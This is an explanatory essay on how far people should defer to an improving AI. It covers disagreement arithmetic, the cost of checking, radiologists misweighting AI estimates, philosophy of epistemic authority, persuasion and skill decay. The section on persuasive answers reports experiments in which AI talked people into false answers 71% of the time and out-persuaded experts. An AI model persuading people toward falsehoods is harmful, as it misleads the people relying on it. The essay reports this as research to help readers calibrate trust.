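| People follow the AI in the wrong cases | Links to sources; certainty scores that match the AI's accuracy; a disclaimer, in one experiment on law school questions | Time spent checking, and testing whether the AI's certainty means anything | People follow right and wrong advice less often, without getting better at telling them apart |

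## How far to defer to an AI that keeps improving

When a person and an AI disagree on a question with two options, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, and their errors are independent, meaning that the AI errs equally often whether the person is right or wrong. In 100 questions, the AI alone will be right on about 27 (0.9 × 0.3 × 100) and the person alone on about 7 (0.1 × 0.7 × 100). The AI is therefore right in 27 of the 34 disagreements, or 79%. In general:

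chance that the AI is right in a disagreement = a × (1 − p) / [a × (1 − p) + p × (1 − a)]

Here a is the AI's chance of being right and p is the person's. The result is above 50% whenever a is greater than p, so the person should side with whichever is more likely to be right on that question.

A person's overall accuracy is only a first estimate of p. Someone who is right 70% of the time may have good reason to be 95% sure of one answer, perhaps because they looked it up last week. The table shows how often the AI would be right when it and the person disagree.

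| Person's chance of being right | AI that is right 90% of the time | AI that is right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79% | 95% |
| 95% | 32% | 72% |

A person who is 95% sure of an answer should overrule an AI that is right 90% of the time, but not one that is right 98% of the time. An update to the AI can therefore make overruling it a mistake, even though the person knows as much as before.

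Being 95% sure counts only if the person is right 95% of the time when they feel that sure. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who is right on only 55% of such answers should expect the AI that is right 90% of the time to be right in 88% of disagreements about them. The AI may also do better than usual on questions that people feel sure about, because many of them are easy. If it is right on 99% of these, it will be right in 84% of disagreements even with someone who is right on 95% of them.

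When a question has more than two possible answers, a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, this happened in 28% of the cases where participants rejected a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Looking for a third answer is then more useful than choosing between the two.

### When the person and the AI agree

Agreement between a person and an AI is reassuring only to the extent that they make different mistakes. They may share errors because they learned from the same textbook or are looking at the same blurred photograph. The table compares independent errors with shared ones, for an AI that is right on 90 of 100 questions and a person who is right on 70.

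| Result | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 68 |
| Only the AI right | 27 | 22 |
| Only the person right | 7 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 8 |
| Share of agreements that are right | 95% | 89% |
| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | 79% | 92% |

When a person and an AI tend to make the same mistakes, an answer they agree on is no more likely to be right than any other answer from the AI. But the person has more reason to defer when the two disagree, because the person rarely catches the AI's mistakes.

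Many people would check an answer only when they disagree with it. If their errors are independent of the AI's, they would check 34 answers, including 7 of the AI's 10 mistakes. They would check 24 answers, including only 2 of those mistakes, if they tend to make the same errors as the AI. A clinic can find out which case applies by having nurses record their own answers before seeing the software's, then comparing both with confirmed diagnoses.

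### When checking is worth its cost

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task. In plain terms, their formula for the benefit of checking is:

benefit = chance the AI is wrong × chance the check finds the error × (chance the redone work is right × value of a right answer over a wrong one − cost of redoing it) − cost of checking

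Suppose an AI gets 10% of tasks wrong, and checking a task costs £5 and catches 80% of errors. A worker redoes the tasks where the check finds an error, at £20 each, and gets 70% of them right. If a right answer is worth £200 more than a wrong one, redoing a task adds £140 on average before the £20 cost, so checking gains 0.1 × 0.8 × (£140 − £20) − £5, or £4.60 per task. If the AI improves until it gets only 2% of tasks wrong, the same check loses about £3 per task. If a right answer is instead worth £2,000 more than a wrong one, checking the improved AI gains about £17 per task.

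So a better AI justifies less checking of routine work, but not necessarily of work where a mistake would be very serious. The formula leaves out the harm from rejecting right answers, which matters more as the AI improves.

### Broken legs and other exceptions

Meehl, whose 1954 book compared experts with formulas, also gave the classic example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula. Broken legs are rare, so a formula based on past behaviour is unlikely to include them, but anyone can see that a broken leg will probably keep him from going.

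An exception like this has to be strong as well as new. A fact justifies overruling an AI that is right 90% of the time only if it is more than nine times as common in cases the AI gets wrong as in cases it gets right. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the fact must be more than 49 times as common. A broken leg easily passes both tests, but an impression that a patient is unusually anxious probably passes neither.

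People tend to think they have found an exception to a model's forecasts more often than they have. Extra information usually did not help the experts in Grove and Meehl's review, and hurricane forecasters and Dietvorst's participants both tended to make a model's forecasts worse by changing them. The most encouraging evidence for human changes comes from the supply chain companies that Dietvorst and colleagues describe, where only large changes reduced error. Planners may make large changes because they know something specific, such as that an order was cancelled, and small ones on little more than a hunch.

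An organisation can test its overrides by recording the reason for each one. Suppose nurses overrule a clinic's software 50 times and are right 20 times and wrong 30 times, so the overrides add ten mistakes overall. Perhaps the nurses made 12 of the overrides because of ink or dirt on the skin, and were right in 10 of them. They made the other 38 because the result "didn't look right", and were right in 10 of those too. The clinic should let nurses keep overruling the software for ink or dirt, and send the cases that don't look right to a doctor.

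### Radiologists who misjudge what the AI adds

People can also combine their own useful information badly with the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays and estimated the chance of each disease. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the X-ray. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

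The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with confidence that a disease was absent and fell when its prediction was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they could contribute something the AI lacked.

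Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes that together explain the result. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, when the correct weight was 1, and gave their own judgment a weight of 0.88. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose, for example, that a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a result that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If this evidence is entirely new, the odds should rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would move only to about 30%, which is too low. But if the AI has picked up the same shadow that the radiologist already noticed, its result adds nothing and the estimate should stay at 20%, so 30% is too high.

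Ignoring the overlap can even lead people to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, a radiologist who has studied an image thinks the chance is 60%, and an AI estimates 30% from the same image. The radiologist should probably lower their estimate, but treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence would lead them to raise it, because 30% is above the 10% base rate. In 22.5% of the assessments, the radiologist should have moved in the opposite direction from the one they would have taken if the AI's estimate were independent.

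Telling these radiologists to trust the AI more would correct only one of the two mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid both, a hospital should usually give each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see the AI's estimate. For cloudy areas in the lung, they calculate that the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more of the cases, up to about half, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. The hospital can use the AI's uncertainty to choose which cases to send them.

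This fits the wider finding that people working with AI usually do worse than the better of the two alone, but the exact division of work may change as AI improves. The AI in this study was an image classifier first described in 2019. An AI that also read the clinical history would reduce the radiologists' advantage, and one that explained which part of the image it relied on might help them see the overlap. Individual results also differed from the average, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI's help.

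### Should an authority's view replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about human experts. An epistemic authority is someone much better placed than another person to know the truth about a subject. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) reviews the dispute over how to respond to such a person's view. Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, the position that the authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where p is the claim in question. Critics, including Jennifer Lackey and Jäger, answer that people should often, or always, weigh the authority's view together with their own reasons.

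The main argument for preemption, from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is based on track records. If an authority is right more often than I am, following it every time makes me as accurate as it is, and any departure risks making me less accurate. The argument holds for someone whose departures are no better than random.

A person who can recognise exceptions can do better than that, though the gain may be small. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 questions, with the same accuracy on every subject, and a person has special knowledge that makes them right 95% of the time on 20 of the questions. By trusting themselves on those 20 and the AI on the rest, they would score 91. But if they overestimate their accuracy on those 20 and it is really 75%, they would score 87. Weighing one's own reasons is better in principle, but preemption can still be better for people who overestimate themselves.

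Jäger's first objection to preemption is that authorities do not know everything. He gives the example of the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed. The instructor knew the route by heart but may never have considered the trainee's reasons, some of which may have been good.

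Defenders of preemption have tried to allow for such cases. Constantin and Grundmann discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann accept that the layperson may rely on this observation, but say that the question has moved outside the astronomer's authority because anyone can settle it by looking. Jäger replies that the astronomer would then also lose authority when the layperson does see the comet, which is absurd. His reply is convincing, and the case resembles Meehl's broken leg because the layperson has a plain fact that the astronomer did not take into account.

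Another dispute concerns cases where a person's own reasons agree with the authority's view. Katherine Dormandy argues that the two together can support a belief better than the authority's view alone. Defenders of preemption answer that the authority has probably considered those reasons already, so adding them would count them twice. Jäger doubts that this worry can be made precise. The radiologists' behavior suggests that it can, because they counted evidence from the image as new when the AI had already used it. Dormandy's argument works when a person's reason adds new information, as a patient's clinical history did in that experiment.

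Lackey objects that people can choose the wrong authority. Someone raised among extremists may sincerely judge that the group's leader is the best guide to the truth. If the leader's views then replace all of that person's own reasons, the person has no way to correct the mistake. Jäger replies that the leader is not a real authority, because a real one must know better, but admits that this doesn't help people who have already chosen badly. A user who wrongly believes that a chatbot is an expert is in the same position. Measured reliability gives that user a way to discover the mistake without depending on the chatbot's own answers.

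Jäger also argues that people want more from an authority than true beliefs. A good teacher wants pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong, which pupils can't do if they just replace that reasoning with the teacher's conclusion. This is a strong reason for a student to argue with an AI before accepting its answer, but a weak one for a patient who needs the right dose tonight.

### Whether an AI can be an authority

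Rico Hauswald extended this debate to AI in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). Like Hauswald, Lange thinks in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) that some AI systems may be epistemic authorities, provided that authority depends on being reliable and better placed to know, and does not require having beliefs or intending to communicate.

Others disagree. *Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) argues that AI cannot have genuine expertise because expertise requires understanding. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) argues that language models cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable.

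These objections may show that "authority" is the wrong word for an AI, but they don't show that deferring to an AI leads to more mistakes. People rely on thermometers, which have no understanding and can't be held accountable. Understanding may still matter in unfamiliar cases, where an AI that has only learned patterns might fail without warning. Accountability matters too, for reasons other than accuracy.

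Lange thinks preemption is riskier with AI than with human experts. An AI's success on average can make people assume that it has already considered their reasons, and many systems give no sign of hesitation when they are wrong. Lange therefore proposes that people defer to a system with an established advantage unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the field in which someone has tested the AI.
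- Evidence suggests that the AI is biased or makes the same error repeatedly.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a way of adding the AI's view to one's own reasons. In practice it is closer to preemption with exceptions, because a user who finds that none of the four conditions holds adopts the AI's answer. That makes it easier to follow than a rule requiring people to weigh everything, which the radiologists did badly. Its weak point is the last condition, since almost anyone can think of something the AI might have missed. The condition would be harder to abuse if the new fact had to be strong enough to outweigh the AI's record, as a broken leg is.

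### Evidence that goes out of date

Any such rule depends on a record of reliability, and records of AI performance go out of date quickly. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other leading models in the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

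A manager who tried AI on such projects in 2025 and gave up was right at the time. Suppose a freelancer charges £300, judging whether an AI's attempt is good enough costs £20, and the manager tries the AI first and hires the freelancer only if it fails. Leaving aside the cost of the AI itself, a 2.5% success rate saves an average of £7.50 per project in freelancer fees, which is a net loss of £12.50 after the cost of judging. At a 41.3% success rate, the same policy saves about £104 per project after that cost. An AI that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore be well worth trying, as long as failures are easy to recognise.

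The opposite mistake is to assume that a new version is better at everything. Its average accuracy can rise while its accuracy on one kind of case falls, and half of the success rate in this example depends on which product the manager buys. A clinic could keep a private set of test photographs, run every new version on them before using it, and record the version and date beside each accuracy figure. It should then reconsider when staff may overrule the software, because the more accurate the software is, the more confident they need to be to overrule it.

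### Persuasive answers

As AI improves, it also becomes more persuasive, which can make people defer to it more even where its answers are no more accurate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The decision to donate has no correct answer, so the study measures influence rather than accuracy.

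Being persuaded by an AI is weak evidence that its answer is true. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for true answers and 71% of the time when it argued for false ones. If such an AI argued for the truth half the time, only about 53% of its persuasive answers would be right (81 / (81 + 71)). Most AI products are not instructed to argue for falsehoods, so a higher share of their persuasive answers will be right, but almost entirely because the AI is right more often to begin with.

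Readers are safer if they decide how much weight an AI deserves before reading its argument. The argument can still be useful if it contains something they can check, such as a calculation or a source.

### How a better AI can lead to worse results

Two mathematical models from 2026 show that, under their assumptions, people's responses to improving AI could cancel the improvement. The models don't measure how often this happens.

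Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among projects. Each project takes some time to set up. The AI then attempts it, and the worker spends more time reviewing and correcting the result. The chance of success is:

chance of success = 1 − (chance the AI fails) × e^(−t)

Here t is the time the worker spends on review, and e is about 2.718, so an hour of review fixes about 63% of the AI's failures. The worker chooses t to complete as many successful projects as possible, given how good they believe the AI is.

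The table works this out for a worker with 100 hours and a setup time of one hour per project.

| AI's actual success rate | Success rate the worker believes | Hours of review per project | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 1.15 | 32 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.80 | 33 |
| 26% | 50% | 0 | 26 |
| 26% | 26% | 0.69 | 37 |
| 26% | 0% | 1.15 | 36 |

For the worker who overrates the AI, an improvement from 10% to 26% reduces successes from 33 to 26, which is fewer than with no AI. This worker takes on many more projects but stops reviewing them. A worker who thinks the AI is useless has only one fewer success than a worker who judges it correctly. Qi and Wang prove more generally that, in their model, underrating an AI slows the gains from improvement, while overrating it enough can reverse them over some range.

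Underrating the AI does little harm only if the worker still uses its output. Someone who refuses to use it would lose all of its benefit. The model also assumes that people overrate a better AI by a constant factor, but experience might correct them. Qi and Wang doubt that it will correct them fully, because performance varies from task to task, new versions arrive within months, and people often never learn whether an answer they rejected was right.

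In the model by Huang and colleagues, improving an AI can make results worse even when workers judge its reliability perfectly. Suppose a worker is right 75% of the time, and the effort of doing a task costs them £2. A right answer is worth £14 more than a wrong one to the worker and £26 more to the employer. Checking the AI's answers isn't worthwhile because the worker is poor at it. If the AI is right 60% of the time, handing over the task saves the worker £2 of effort but loses them £2.10 in expected rewards, so they do it themselves. If the AI improves to 65%, the expected loss falls to £1.40, so they hand it over. Accuracy then drops from 75% to 65%, which costs the employer an average of £2.60 per task.

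The change is sudden because a small improvement in the AI is enough to make it worthwhile to hand over every task. Workers who check well can hand over the task and still catch many of the errors, so their results improve. Huang and colleagues conclude that skill at checking becomes more important than skill at doing the work. This follows from their model but has not yet been properly tested. They applied the model to one clinician, who got 17 of 38 cases right alone and 15 right with an AI's help, in about a third less time. The two-case difference could easily be due to chance.

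An employer could correct the imbalance by rewarding careful checking as well as finished tasks. Telling workers how accurate the AI is would help the overconfident worker in Qi and Wang's model, but not the worker in Huang's, who already knows.

### Keeping the skill to check

People who defer to an AI get less practice at the task, and may lose the ability to notice when the AI is wrong. Lange makes this argument about doctors, lawyers and engineers, and hopes that looking for exceptions will keep them in practice. Lange offers no measurements of how fast skill declines. If exceptions are rare, looking for them may not be enough practice.

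Whether lost skill matters depends on how the AI fails. Suppose a medical AI is right 90% of the time, and staff notice 80% of its errors and correct 70% of those they notice. Together they are right 95.6% of the time. The AI then improves to 98%, but the staff lose skill, noticing only 30% of errors and correcting half of those. Together they are then right 98.3% of the time, so patients with ordinary cases are still better off.

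The loss of skill is dangerous in unusual cases. If a new type of camera reduces the AI's accuracy to 60%, staff who had kept their skills would raise it to about 82%, but staff who are out of practice would raise it only to 66%. If the software stops working altogether, the clinic must rely entirely on the staff's unaided skill.

A clinic could have each nurse sort a small random sample of photographs every month before seeing the software's results. This would maintain some of the nurses' skill and show the clinic how accurate they currently are, which it needs to know to decide when they should overrule the software. The sample should include some difficult cases and known software errors, since a nurse could score well on ordinary photographs and still misjudge the ones the software gets wrong.
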